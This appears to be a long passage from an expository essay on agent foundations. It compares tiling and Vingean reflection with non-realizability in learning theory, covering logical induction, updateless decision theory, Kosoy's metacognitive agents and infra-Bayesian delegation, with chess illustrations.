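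In *Deference Done Better* (2021), Kevin Dorst and four coauthors identify the weaker condition that matters for decisions. An agent totally trusts an adviser if, for every quantity and every number *t*, learning that the adviser's estimate is at least *t* would make the agent's own estimate at least *t*. They prove that, when there are finitely many possibilities, total trust holds exactly when the agent would let the adviser choose for it in every decision problem.

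An agent can apply this idea to itself if it is unsure what its own evidence supports. *Evidence* argues that such uncertainty is usually rational and that people should trust their evidence anyway. An agent that has not finished a calculation is in a similar position, since it has all the data but does not know what follows from them.

Huttegger proves that a change from one set of probabilities to one of several others can count as learning some fact, possibly one the agent has no words for, exactly when the old probabilities are a weighted average of the new ones. This limits how different a trusted successor's beliefs can be. If the agent gives a hypothesis probability zero, every new set with a positive weight in the average must also give it zero. The agent therefore cannot regard its successor's beliefs as the result of learning if the successor gives that hypothesis a positive probability,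 as a successor with a larger hypothesis class would.

### When the successor only has more time

Now suppose the prize is in the left box if a certain calculation gives an even number, and in the right box if it gives an odd one. The agent knows exactly what the calculation is, but carrying it out would take an hour. The agent has only a minute before it must choose, and its later self will have a day.

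Waiting still seems to be worth 100 points, compared with 50 for choosing a box now. But the proof of Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because ordinary probability theory, which the proof uses, assumes logical omniscience. A logically omniscient agent would already know where the prize is and could earn 100 points immediately, so it would gain nothing from extra computing time. A real agent gives each box a probability of one half, which breaks the rules the proof depends on.

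The agent and its later self have the same evidence here. To approve of waiting, the agent needs reasonable probabilities for statements it has not had time to work out.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, supplies such probabilities. A logical inductor assigns prices to mathematical statements, as a betting market would, and revises them every day. A ticket on a statement pays 1 point if it turns out to be true, so its price serves as a probability. The inductor sets its prices so that no trader whose betting strategy a computer can carry out efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

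Demski and colleagues explain why the definition of a logical inductor limits the traders' computing power. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that an agent who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. This test is fair only if the bookmaker knows no more than the agent, but a bookmaker who knows every logical consequence of the agent's beliefs knows much more. A logical inductor only has to avoid losing to bookmakers who use simple strategies and limited computation.

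Suppose every program in a list prints 0, and program number *n* takes 2^*n* steps. A trader can use the simple strategy of buying the statement "program *n* prints 0" on day *n*. As in Kosoy's forecaster, which borrowed this method, the price must approach 1, or the trader would make unlimited profits. Nobody could finish running program 100 by day 100, so the inductor has learned what the programs do without running them.

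Logical inductors also satisfy a form of the reflection principle. An inductor's current price for a statement matches its current expectation of the statement's later price. This is guaranteed only in the limit, and early prices can be almost anything.

### An agent that comes to trust its own choices

Sam Eisenstat used logical induction to prove a tiling result, and Alex Appel wrote it up and listed its shortcomings. Each day the agent takes action 0 or action 1, and its utility is a known, computable function of the whole infinite sequence of actions. The agent uses a logical inductor to estimate the utility of each action and takes the one with the higher estimate.

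The utility function has to be continuous, meaning that enough early actions determine the total to any desired precision. For example, if the reward on day *n* counts for 1/2^*n*, then everything after day 20 is worth less than a millionth of the total, and in the long run every plan looks equally good. To avoid this, Eisenstat rescales utility each day so that the amount later actions can still change stays roughly the same.

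Let *B* be another algorithm that could take over for the next *k* days, where *k* is any fixed number. Let *G*ₙ(*B*) be the rescaled gain that the agent expects on day *n* from letting it do so. The theorem states that, for every efficiently computable *B*,

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\,G_n(B)\;\le\;0.$$

The agent eventually sees no advantage in letting *B* choose. This holds for one day because the agent takes whichever action it expects to be better. For two days, the agent considers what its next self would think if *B* had chosen today. That self would also rather choose than leave the choice to *B*. By the logical form of reflection, the agent's expectations today agree with what it expects its next self to think, so it concludes the same today. Repeating the argument extends the result to *k* days.

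The proof requires the agent's estimate for "whatever action I choose" to approach its estimate for the specific action it chooses, even if it supposes that another algorithm chose the last few actions. Some environments make this impossible. For example, an environment might simulate the agent and give 1 point for whichever of two actions the agent does not take. The agent may give each action a probability of one half, so each seems worth half a point, but it will get no points whichever it chooses.

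A more serious restriction is that the agent must be able to write out *B*'s actions in advance, so *B* cannot depend on the inductor's future prices. *B* can hardly even observe its surroundings, because the agent would then have to simulate those too. As Appel points out, an agent that trusts only what it can fully simulate avoids almost all of the hard part of tiling. The theorem gives the agent a reason not to hand control to something simpler than itself, but it does not cover when to hand control to something smarter, which is the case that Vinge's principle makes difficult.

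The fixed number of days is also hard to remove. Appel compares the agent to a swimmer heading for an island that keeps receding. The swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would arrive, but still stay on land for fear of giving up partway. If a swimmer has a 99.9 percent chance of continuing after each stroke, independently of the others, the chance of completing a thousand strokes is only about 37 percent. An agent that has to trust itself for longer and longer periods needs its estimates for all those days to be accurate at once, but logical induction guarantees only that each one becomes accurate eventually.

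Other obstacles on Appel's list concern what the agent can learn or remember. An agent gets no feedback on actions it never takes, which may include rewriting its own source code. If the agent forgets some of its past actions, its future self may judge a plan using less information than the agent has now, so deferring to that self is no longer clearly wise. Because utility here depends only on actions, the setting cannot represent an environment that predicts the agent. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent reconsiders its past choices, finds that it would have earned more by always taking both boxes, and learns to take both.

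### Choosing one response at a time

Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) and reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. If the agent's prospects depend only on how it behaves, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen a policy with the same behavior from the start. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the calculation settles every future choice, so the agent has no later self whose decisions it needs to trust. They add that no powerful agent could work out all its responses in advance.

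An earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses a response only when a situation comes up, though it still judges that response by the agent's prior. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a 75 percent chance that its other self presses red, pressing green has an expected value of $2.50 and pressing red $3.75. It therefore presses red, even though it would rewire its other self to press green if it could.

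The main theorem for UDT 1.0 requires five assumptions, including one about coordination that rules out such cases:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action forces the agent's response to one other observation, and the forced response does not modify the agent again.
- Fairness: rewiring oneself is worth exactly as much as only pretending to, for an agent that would already have given the forced response. A robot gains nothing from the soldering iron itself.
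- Coordination: the agent is certain that the response it will choose by itself is also part of the best pair of responses.
- Self-knowledge: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, but it need not know which actions this leads to.
- Faith in its own maximization: the agent expects "the response that my calculation picks" to be at least as valuable as the best specific response.

From these, Demski and colleagues conclude that the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The proof compares such an action *m* with the best action that leaves the agent unchanged:

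1. By fairness, *m* is worth as much as an innocent action combined with the forced response.
2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair of an innocent action and any response.
3. By the agent's faith in its maximization, the best pair is worth no more than the best innocent action combined with "whatever response the joint calculation picks".
4. By coordination, the later self will pick that response by itself.
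5. By self-knowledge, the agent already expects its later self to do this, so the last part adds nothing. The best innocent action is worth at least as much as *m*.

The agent approves its later self without knowing what that self will do, as Vingean reflection requires. It only has to know which rule its later self follows. Both selves use the same prior, so the later one adds only a calculation that the earlier one has not carried out.

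The assumption about maximization is very strong. Suppose a chess player thinks that moving the knight gives a 70 percent chance of winning and that every other move is worse. The player must then give at least a 70 percent chance of winning to "the move I will choose after thinking". This rules out a player who fears that further thought might lead to a worse move, gives it 65 percent, and so would rather commit to the knight immediately. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". In effect, the agent is logically omniscient about the value of its own future choices, though not about the choices themselves.

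The proof also needs probabilities about the agent's own probabilities. A 2013 framework by Paul Christiano and others makes these consistent, but it is infeasible to compute. Self-modification in this model means forcing one response, not installing a better algorithm. The theorem gives conditions under which an agent can leave a later self of the same design alone, but no way to judge a successor that thinks in a new way.

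### Thinking as observation

Demski and colleagues want to combine UDT with logical induction, but UDT acts on the agent's prior, and a logical inductor's early beliefs are nearly arbitrary. They illustrate a possible solution with a variant of counterfactual mugging. The player first sees some practice tosses of a biased coin and can estimate the bias. Omega then asks for $10 if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega pays $100 to a player who would have paid on heads.

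If Omega predicts what the player would do after seeing the same practice tosses, the player should use them and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the player might have seen, the player should ignore the ones it saw and always pay. UDT gives the right answer in both cases. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat its own thinking the same way, using the results unless it has a good reason not to.

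For this, the agent needs to say what it observes when it thinks. Eisenstat's unpublished proposal is to treat each day's complete list of prices as an observation. Write *P*ₙ₋₁ for the agent's probabilities on day *n* − 1, and *Q* for a possible price list on day *n*. For each statement φ, the proposal requires that

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi)=\sum_Q P_{n-1}(\text{the prices on day } n \text{ will be } Q)\;Q[\varphi].$$

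This is the same reflection principle, applied to an agent that learns by thinking. If the prices are rounded so that only finitely many price lists are possible, each day's change in beliefs becomes an ordinary Bayesian update on the new prices.

The equation does not ensure that the agent has sensible expectations about its own thinking. An agent certain that its prices would never change would satisfy it, and would have assigned probability zero to every change that did occur. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some further conditions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem, but have not proved one.

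### Hypotheses that name a program

Kosoy's metacognitive agents learn about computations by running programs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives such an agent an external interface for acting on the world and observing what happens, and an internal interface for running any program and observing its output. The agent can then use a learning algorithm to form beliefs about programs it has not run.

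An agent that can name programs can use a new kind of hypothesis, such as "the world behaves as program *q* does". It can state this hypothesis without running *q*, so the hypothesis takes little computation even if *q* is enormous. The argument for irreflexivity, by contrast, assumes that an agent has to run its hypotheses. By writing down a successor's source code, the agent can include in its prior a successor that it could never simulate.

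The agent's predictions are then only as good as its beliefs about what *q* would output. If the agent is sure that a chess machine runs a particular program, it can run the program on a simple position to learn what the machine would play there. It can also watch the machine to learn what the program returns in positions that would take the agent too long to analyze.

Kosoy points out that the external world can be realizable for such an agent, as long as the world is computable, because some program describes it exactly. Even "a program drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior generates the world" is a simple hypothesis to state. But no computable hypothesis gives the right output for every program, since it would have to determine which programs never finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible. The agent's problem is therefore still non-realizable, but its hypotheses now leave out the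 truth about computations instead of the truth about the world.

Credal sets can help here, because a partial rule about programs can be true even if no complete description is available. In the earlier example of the hour-long calculation, suppose a program *D* is meant to find the prize in puzzles of this kind, and the agent must decide whether to let *D* choose. The agent runs both *D* and the official calculation on many small puzzles and finds that they always agree. It can then adopt the hypothesis "*D* agrees with the calculation on every puzzle", which leaves both results on the large puzzle open. Under this hypothesis, letting *D* choose guarantees 100 points, while the agent alone can guarantee only 50 by tossing a coin, so it approves *D* without predicting which box *D* will open.

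This comes close to what Vingean reflection requires, except that the agent has evidence instead of a proof. The weak point is the step from small puzzles to large ones. Another program might match the calculation on every puzzle that takes less than a minute and fail on all the others, and the agent would not have time to run a test that reveals the difference. The agent needs a prior that favors the right generalizations about programs, and finding one is an open problem in Kosoy's agenda.

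Kosoy also suspects that agents never run out of such rules to discover. The conjecture is that every true hypothesis of a suitable kind has a true refinement that no finite list of memorized facts could produce. The last condition matters because a hypothesis can always improve by memorizing one more fact, which is not very interesting even when the fact has infinitely many consequences. For example, an agent that knows that 2 + 2 = 4 can predict every program that begins "if 2 + 2 = 4, output 0". Kosoy thinks the conjecture is very probable but has not proved it.

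### What a metacognitive agent could guarantee

Defining regret for a metacognitive agent requires deciding how much the agent should know about computations. Suppose that in every round a program's output determines which of two boxes holds a prize worth 100 points, and the agent has time to run half of these programs. An agent that ignored its internal interface could guarantee an average of 50 points a round, while a logically omniscient agent would earn 100. Kosoy's benchmark compares the agent with the best policy that uses the programs it can run. That policy runs the program when it has time and tosses a coin when it doesn't, which guarantees an average of 75 points. The benchmark would rise if the agent had a true hypothesis about the programs it cannot run.

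*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests starting with simple classes of hypotheses about computations, such as finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states. Algorithms already exist that identify an unknown automaton using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with its number of states. In one kind of query, the algorithm runs the automaton on a chosen input, which a metacognitive agent can do directly. In the other, the algorithm proposes a complete description of the automaton and receives an input on which the description fails, if there is one. An agent has no teacher to provide these counterexamples, but if it has to predict a series of outputs, each wrong prediction is a counterexample.

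Running programs also helps an agent avoid traps. Most programs have no lasting effect on the outside world, so the agent can test them freely and learn from its mistakes. It can test a successor's program this way before handing over control, which may be irreversible. Kosoy notes exceptions, such as code that exploits a flaw in the agent's own hardware. A capable successor might contain such code, so it is among the riskiest programs to test.

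Finding the best policy when there may be traps is computationally hard, even with only a few simple hypotheses. Kosoy proposes that the agent treat its own prior as a program and look for regularities in it. For example, it might learn that a simple rule picks out actions that are safe according to its prior. Planning with that rule is easier than planning with the full prior, but it does not provide missing information. If misery is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, the agent cannot compute which door to avoid.

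### Self-improvement without a separate successor

Kosoy defined recursive self-improvement for metacognitive agents in a 2023 talk and wrote the definition down only later. Each hypothesis about computations comes with a prior over more detailed hypotheses that the agent should consider if the first one is true. Suppose the agent learns that every program in a large family depends only on the first three of its 20 yes-or-no inputs. Each program then has 256 possible rules, and the agent can find the right one in eight runs. Without this knowledge, the agent might have to try all 2^20 (about a million) combinations of inputs.

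A self-improving agent has to use what it has learned in this way. Kosoy's definition requires the agent to have low enough regret for every hypothesis in its class. It also requires that, for each hypothesis Θ in the class, the class contain a "metahypothesis", according to which the prior associated with Θ is correct. The metahypothesis specifies this prior indirectly, by naming a program that computes it, and must not be much more complex than Θ. If Θ is true, the agent can therefore learn both Θ and how to use it to learn faster.

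The definition is partly circular, because beliefs about all programs include beliefs about the program that specifies them. Kosoy uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that consistent beliefs exist.

An agent of this kind improves its learning by adopting new hypotheses, so it never has to approve a rewritten version of itself. This avoids the tiling problem for the improvements the definition covers. But building a separate successor is still an action in the external world, and the agent has to judge it as it would judge *D*.

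Logical inductors and metacognitive agents both assign degrees of belief to facts they have not had time to compute. Kosoy's main objection to logical induction is that it guarantees good beliefs but not good decisions. Its guarantees also hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long they take to hold. A logical inductor learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, whereas a metacognitive agent chooses which programs to run and can look for the answers it needs. Kosoy adds that logical induction is not designed to run in feasible time and does not use what it has learned to improve its own learning.

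These are fair criticisms, but logical induction is a complete algorithm with proven properties, while Kosoy has so far described metacognitive agents mainly through definitions and sketches. The two lines of work may be converging. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says Appel's regret bounds have important connections to logical induction and finally provide a sketch of a unified picture of the two approaches. Kosoy writes that the metacognitive agent framework seems increasingly important, "but an in-depth analysis is still pending."

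## Whether the two difficulties are the same

A metacognitive agent can write down its successor's exact program and still be unable to predict what the successor will do. So whether successors are a case of non-realizability depends on what counts as having a hypothesis. The inclusion claim is that successors are always a case of non-realizability. The sufficiency claim is that, in addition, a predecessor could use a solution to non-realizability to decide which successors to approve.

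Both claims are easier to judge on particular cases:

| Case | Is the truth outside the agent's prior? | Does the agent face a smarter agent whose choices it can't predict? |
|---|---|---|
| A turbulent river | yes | no |
| Tic-tac-toe against a genius | no, in anything that affects the result | no |
| A later self that will see where the prize is | no | it can't predict the choice, but the later self is only better informed |
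| A successor with a known program that takes too long to run | depends on what counts as a hypothesis | yes |

### Rivers, solved games and known programs

An agent that decides each day whether to open a floodgate cannot track every eddy in the river, so none of its hypotheses describes the water exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives "the real world is too complex" as the first of four reasons for non-realizability, and this reason applies whether or not the world contains other agents. Vinge's argument does not apply to the river, because being able to predict every eddy would not make someone good at anything else.

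Tic-tac-toe has neither difficulty. A player who has mastered the game can force a draw even if the opponent chooses between equally good moves by a rule that the player could never work out and that is outside the player's prior. Chess positions with up to seven pieces, which computers have solved, also have neither difficulty.

The two-box example from the previous section is the reverse of the river example. The agent's prior contains the truth throughout, but the agent cannot predict what its later self will choose. An agent can therefore be unsure what its later self will do, yet sure of the outcome, even if its prior is not misspecified. However, the later self in this example has only seen more and is no more intelligent.

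The successor with a known program is the hardest case to classify. Suppose the predecessor knows that its successor runs one of two programs and gives each a prior weight of one half. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem then applies in principle, because the true program has positive prior weight. But to update on even one of the successor's moves, the predecessor would have to run both programs, and it lacks the time.

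This successor is realizable if having a hypothesis only means being able to name it, but not if it means being able to compute its predictions. Under the second definition the inclusion claim is true but close to a restatement of Vinge's principle, since the successor counts as non-realizable because the predecessor can't compute what it will do.

Even that is not quite right for a single successor, because it is easy to give the truth a weight above zero over a finite number of moves. If a chess game lasts 40 moves a side, with 20 legal moves each time, there are about 10^104 possible games. A player who gives each game the same weight has a grain of truth. By the earlier bound for Bayesian forecasters, the player's total log loss can exceed that of a perfect forecaster by at most ln(20^80), or about 240, but this is exactly the loss from guessing every move at random. When an agent makes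 one decision about a finite future, it matters how much weight the truth has and whether the agent can act on it, and we learn very little about either from knowing that the weight is above zero.

### What forecasts of the moves leave out

RandomBlue, the program that picks moves at random using an observer's probabilities for Deep Blue's moves, shows another difference. A Bayesian with a misspecified prior, such as the one who considered only the 0.7 and 0.3 coins, has consistent beliefs that are wrong. The observer of Deep Blue is right, but the observer's beliefs are inconsistent because no single distribution over games gives both the move forecasts and the expectation that Deep Blue will win.

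A credal set can represent the belief about the result. It contains every distribution over whole games that gives Deep Blue at least a 0.9 probability of winning. The set is convex, because any mixture of two such distributions also gives Deep Blue at least 0.9. A bet that Deep Blue will win has a lower expectation of 0.9. A bet that it will start with any particular move has a lower expectation of 0, because it might win with a different first move. The observer is then confident that Deep Blue will win but has no opinion about its first move.

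Adding the move forecasts to this credal set can leave it empty. For example, a program might play a game of ten turns, going left or right on each and winning only if all ten moves are correct. The rules determine the correct moves, but the observer has no time to work them out, so it gives left and right a probability of 1/2 on every turn, whatever has happened before. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences wins, so these forecasts imply a winning chance of 1/1,024. No distribution satisfies both these forecasts and a winning chance of at least 0.9.

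The observer can make its forecasts compatible with its belief about the result by replacing each forecast with an interval. Since 0.99^10 is about 0.9, the interval must allow the correct move a probability of about 0.99 on every turn. The observer doesn't know which move is correct, so the interval has to run from 0.01 to 0.99. An interval this wide discards useful information. Suppose a bet gains 2 points if the next move is left and loses 1 if it is right. If left has a probability of 1/2, the bet has an expected gain of 0.5. If left has a probability of 0.01, it has an expected loss of 0.97, so the maxmin rule rejects a bet worth taking.

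The observer can keep both beliefs without a credal set by treating the correct moves as unknown. The observer can regard them as ten fair coin tosses and believe that the program finds all ten with probability 0.9 and otherwise plays at random. The observer then assigns probability 1/2 to Left on every turn and at least 0.9 to the program winning. RandomBlue makes each move with the same probability, but its moves are independent of the correct ones. This is the two-box example repeated ten times, with a calculation in place of a hidden prize.

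The observer now gives positive probability to 1,023 answers that the rules make impossible. A logically omniscient agent could not do that, but a logical inductor routinely does it with statements it has not yet settled. RandomBlue therefore points to logical uncertainty as the source of Vingean uncertainty. Credal sets can express confidence about the result, but an agent that also wants sharp forecasts of the moves needs beliefs about computations.

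### Whether to hand over the game

This example uses invented numbers. A predecessor is in the middle of a chess game and can either play on or let a successor take over. It has estimated its chance of winning after each of its 20 legal moves. The estimates range from 0.2 to 0.7, so it gives itself a 0.7 chance of winning if it plays on.

If the predecessor's hypothesis is "the successor may play any of these moves", the worst case is 0.2 and the predecessor keeps control. If the predecessor applied the same reasoning to all the later moves, the worst case would be close to zero, since the successor might make moves that lead to its own checkmate.

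A less pessimistic rule would lead to the same decision. If the ratings are evenly spaced and all 20 moves are equally likely, the successor's move is worth 0.45 on average. No move is worth more than 0.7, so no distribution over the moves is either. A predecessor that judges its successor's moves by its own ratings can never have a reason to delegate, whether it is Bayesian or infra-Bayesian.

Now let the hypothesis be "the successor wins at least 90 percent of games from positions like this". The worst case is 0.9, so the predecessor delegates. To accept this hypothesis, the predecessor has to allow that its own ratings, as those of a weaker player, may be too low for a stronger player's moves.

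The predecessor may be unsure whether the 90 percent hypothesis is true. If it gives that hypothesis a weight *w* and gives the rest to "any move", it should delegate when

$$0.9\,w+0.2\,(1-w)>0.7,$$

which requires *w* to be above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Neither hypothesis predicts the successor's moves, so the predecessor has no exact model of it in either case. The predecessor changes its decision because of one fact about results. Infra-Bayesianism can express that fact and gives a rule for acting on it, but the predecessor still needs a reason to believe that fact.

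### A track record

One source is experience. A successor that won less than 90 percent of its games would have a less than 5 percent chance of winning 29 in a row, so 29 straight wins are reasonable evidence that it wins at least 90 percent. Arbital describes a similar inference about goals. If an agent's past actions have led to results with a simple common description, an observer can guess that those results are its goal and expect more of them.

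Chess programs that start with fewer pieces provide real records of this kind. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports results for a version of the open-source program Leela that starts without a rook. In fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50, this version won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, a score of 75 percent. A player using ordinary chess analysis would consider the starting position lost. Anyone deciding whether to let Leela play from that position would do much better to trust the record than their own assessment of the board.

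But the record depends heavily on the conditions. In the Jerusalem event, humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela, playing without a rook, scored 71 percent in 31 games, but its opponents had an average rating of 2166, compared with 2714 for the grandmasters. The organizers estimate that at this slower speed it would score 50 percent against a player rated about 2400. By the standard rating formula, it would then score only about 14 percent against a player rated 2714.

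Opponents can also learn. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games against a version that gives up its queen for a knight. The program scored over 86 percent in about the first 300 games against strong players, so the organizers allowed an extra second per move. Its performance rating then fell by more than 100 points, partly because many opponents had already practiced at the faster speed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, lost on his first day but later won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. He said that playing many games against another version, which starts without its queen, had helped him.

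An agent's record can also misrepresent its strength because of how it pursues its goal. Leela is set to assume its opponents are strong enough to score 50 percent, so it often allows a quick draw when the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on. Leela therefore performed at a rating of about 2321 against the whole Jerusalem field but 2417 against the titled players in it. Someone who assumed that it always tried as hard as possible to win would have underestimated it.

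### Design, proof and trust

A successor that has never run has no track record, so its predecessor has to judge it by its design. Knowing how a program searches can support what *Vingean reflection* calls a "well-justified but abstract belief" about the program's aim, but it isn't enough to predict whether the program will win 60 or 90 percent of its games.

Proofs of the kind MIRI studied also provide less than the predecessor needs. In the suggester model, where the fallback is to keep playing, a proof shows only that delegating is worth at least 0.7, so the predecessor may delegate but has no reason to prefer it. A proof that the successor wins 90 percent of games would need premises about how its opponents play. If the predecessor can't model those opponents exactly, it has to take the premises from a hypothesis that only partly describes them, so the proof-based approach also encounters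 non-realizability.

Finally, the predecessor could rely on a principle of trust. If it totally trusts the successor in Dorst and coauthors' sense, it only has to learn that the successor estimates its chances at 0.9 or more. The successor can report this number without listing its moves. But an overconfident successor would report the same number, so the predecessor needs a reason to trust the estimate. That reason has to come from a track record, knowledge of the successor's design or an assumption in the prior.

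### Whether the successor wants the same thing

A record of chess wins is useful because both agents want to win. In other settings, a predecessor might know that its successor usually gets what it wants without knowing what that is. In a version of the illustration with this uncertainty, the successor achieves its goal in 90 percent of games. The predecessor gives a probability *g* to that goal being to win, and assumes that with any other goal the successor loses. Delegating is worth 0.9*g*, so the predecessor should delegate only if *g* is above 7/9, or about 78 percent. Even if the successor always achieved its goal, *g* would have to be above 70 percent.

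Learning theorists can reply that goals need no separate treatment. The predecessor cares about its own rewards, and a hypothesis that guarantees high rewards already rules out any successor whose goals would prevent them. The reply is correct when the predecessor's goal is a function of what it observes.

However, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that agents can also value things they never observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, and treats this as a separate problem from non-realizability. The obvious solution is to replace the true goal *u* with its expected value given the observations *o*:

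$$\tilde u(o)=\mathbb{E}[\,u\mid o\,].$$

Suppose an agent wants to minimize malaria but sees only hospital reports. It thinks a report of 100 patients is equally likely to mean 100 or 1,000 cases, so it treats the report as 550 cases, which is wrong in both worlds. A regret bound for *ũ* does not give a regret bound for *u*, because *ũ* averages over possible worlds, while regret is supposed to measure performance in one of them.

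The conversion also depends on what the agent can observe. If the successor receives blood tests where the predecessor received hospital reports, their reward functions apply to different kinds of observation, and no natural prior covers both. Kosoy concludes that in this framework one cannot talk about different agents having aligned preferences. A predecessor that defines its goals through its own observations cannot state the requirement that its successor preserve them. This problem would remain even if non-realizability were completely solved for observed rewards.

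Tiling adds the requirement that goals survive many successions. If each succession independently preserves the goal with 99 percent probability, the chance that the goal survives 69 successions is about one half. A learner that discovers the best action in a fixed environment has no comparable requirement.

### A choice made once

Delegation is much easier if it is reversible. Suppose the predecessor, which wins 70 percent of its games, has 1,000 games to play and can hand over any one of them and then take back control. It can try the successor for 29 games. If the successor loses them all, the predecessor has lost about 20 wins. If the successor wins 90 percent, handing over the other 971 games gains about 194 wins. The predecessor needs no proof and never has to predict a move. For this purpose the successor is one arm of a two-armed bandit, and ordinary learning theory is enough.

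When the handover is permanent, the predecessor can't learn from the result. A regret bound that grows as the square root of the number of rounds is useful over a million rounds but uninformative over one, since an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1 can't lose more than 1 point in a single round anyway. If the successor is bad, the handover is also a trap.

Having the truth in the prior does not remove this problem. The agents in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* have such a prior, but in an unknown environment even Bayes-optimal ones may never come to act optimally. This is strong evidence against the sufficiency claim, because a prior that contains the truth is what a non-realizable learner lacks.

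One approach to traps in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* resembles MIRI's fallback policies. The agent starts with some actions that it knows to be safe. By exploring these, it may discover more safe actions, which it can explore in turn. Kosoy proposes comparing such an agent with the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent could discover this way.

For a predecessor, this would mean testing the successor on practice games or giving it small jobs with limited consequences. But if no safe test reveals what the successor would do with full control, a full handover is not a discoverable safe action, and the benchmark leaves out whatever the predecessor could have gained from it. The predecessor can then keep control forever and have no regret, even if its successor would have been excellent.

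Infra-Bayesianism's developers have been cautious in their claims about reflection. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced the theory as a solution to non-realizability but described its application to reflection as more speculative. In the 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy said of self-modeling that infra-Bayesianism "can help you there also", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is sufficient.

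### The question they share

The best argument for treating the two problems as one is that both come from limited computing power. An agent lacks the computing power to simulate a turbulent river or a game played by a stronger program. It still needs to predict some aspect of each, such as how high the water will rise or who will win, with far less computation than the process itself takes. An agent that models itself has the same problem, by the counting argument.

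The proposed solutions also have a similar form. A tiling proof might show that whatever the successor observes, any action it takes in response is safe. A credal set might require that every even-numbered bit be zero. Both constrain every step of a long process without specifying the details. On AXRP, Kosoy described a convex set of distributions as "some property that you think the world might have". "The successor never takes an unsafe action" is such a property, and an agent could use it as an infra-Bayesian hypothesis.

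This argument is right that the two difficulties share a problem, but that problem is logical uncertainty rather than non-realizability as learning theory defines it. A predecessor can give its successor's true program half of its prior weight and still face the full problem. An agent can also have a misspecified prior for reasons unrelated to computing power. For example, the agent that considered only the 0.7 and 0.3 coins could have added a fair coin with almost no extra computation.

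The reasons a small computation can succeed also differ. A forecaster can predict a river's height from rainfall because most of the small disturbances cancel out, but the forecast fails if engineers divert the river upstream. An observer can predict that Deep Blue will win because it selects its moves for that purpose. If a player blocks its attack, the program looks for another way to win, and the observer still expects it to succeed. A general theory of how to predict large computations would have to include this second kind of regularity. None of the regret bounds so far shows how an agent would discover it in a successor before handing over control.

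### Vingean uncertainty as Knightian uncertainty

In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed treating Vingean uncertainty as a kind of Knightian uncertainty. Ngo begins with minimax, the algorithm that Claude Shannon described for chess. It searches every possible continuation and assumes that both sides play as well as possible. With enough computing power it would play perfectly, but it leaves out much of what a limited player needs to know. For example, a limited player should suspect a trap when a strong opponent seems to blunder, and should keep the position simple when ahead, even if that gives up a little of the advantage.

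Ngo suggests that a player should ask what a position is worth given that the opponent chose to enter it. Say a player thinks that a certain queen sacrifice has a 5 percent chance of being sound. The opponent will certainly play it if it is. If it is unsound, an opponent with good alternatives plays it 1 percent of the time, while one who is losing anyway plays it half the time. When the sacrifice appears on the board, the probability that it is sound rises to

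$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times 0.01}\approx 0.84$$

if the opponent had good alternatives, but only to about 0.10 if the opponent was already losing.

This calculation is ordinary Bayesian reasoning about a fact that the player hasn't had time to work out. Credal sets become useful when the player doesn't know how often the opponent makes such mistakes. If the rate could be anything from 1 to 50 percent, the probability that the sacrifice is sound could be anything from 0.10 to 0.84. Ngo mentions credal sets as one possible tool, which would replace an estimate such as "55 percent" with a range such as "45 to 65 percent".

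The calculation is hard to extend to a whole game. The meaning of a move depends on which alternatives the opponent had, and the value of those alternatives depends on later moves, so every estimate depends on the rest of the game tree. A player who could search the whole tree would not need to think about the opponent's intentions. Ngo therefore proposes starting from positions whose value hardly depends on how they arose, such as a checkmate in one move, and using them to estimate other positions reliably. Ngo has no algorithm for this, but human players seem to do something similar. According to Leela Chess Zero, the humans who beat the program in Jerusalem did so by simplifying into endgames they could win, while most of the program's wins came from complicated tactics.

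Some Bayesians object that "Knightian uncertainty" is only a label for several ordinary kinds of limited knowledge. Ngo's earlier essay *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023) defines the term more specifically, as uncertainty that comes from reasoning about one's own ignorance instead of from one's models of the world. For example, people who once tried to predict the future of science would probably have failed to imagine computer science. They could still have become less confident in their predictions by reasoning that new sciences would emerge that they couldn't foresee.

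By that definition, uncertainty about Deep Blue's next move is largely Knightian, because the observer knows that the program's search finds things the observer has missed. Whether it will win is not uncertain in this way, because the observer can predict a win from a model of what the program is searching for. A predecessor that uses the maxmin rule needs to treat the two differently. It can delegate without predicting its successor's moves. But if it also allows for the successor having any aim at all, the worst case is a successor that tries to lose, and the predecessor will never delegate.
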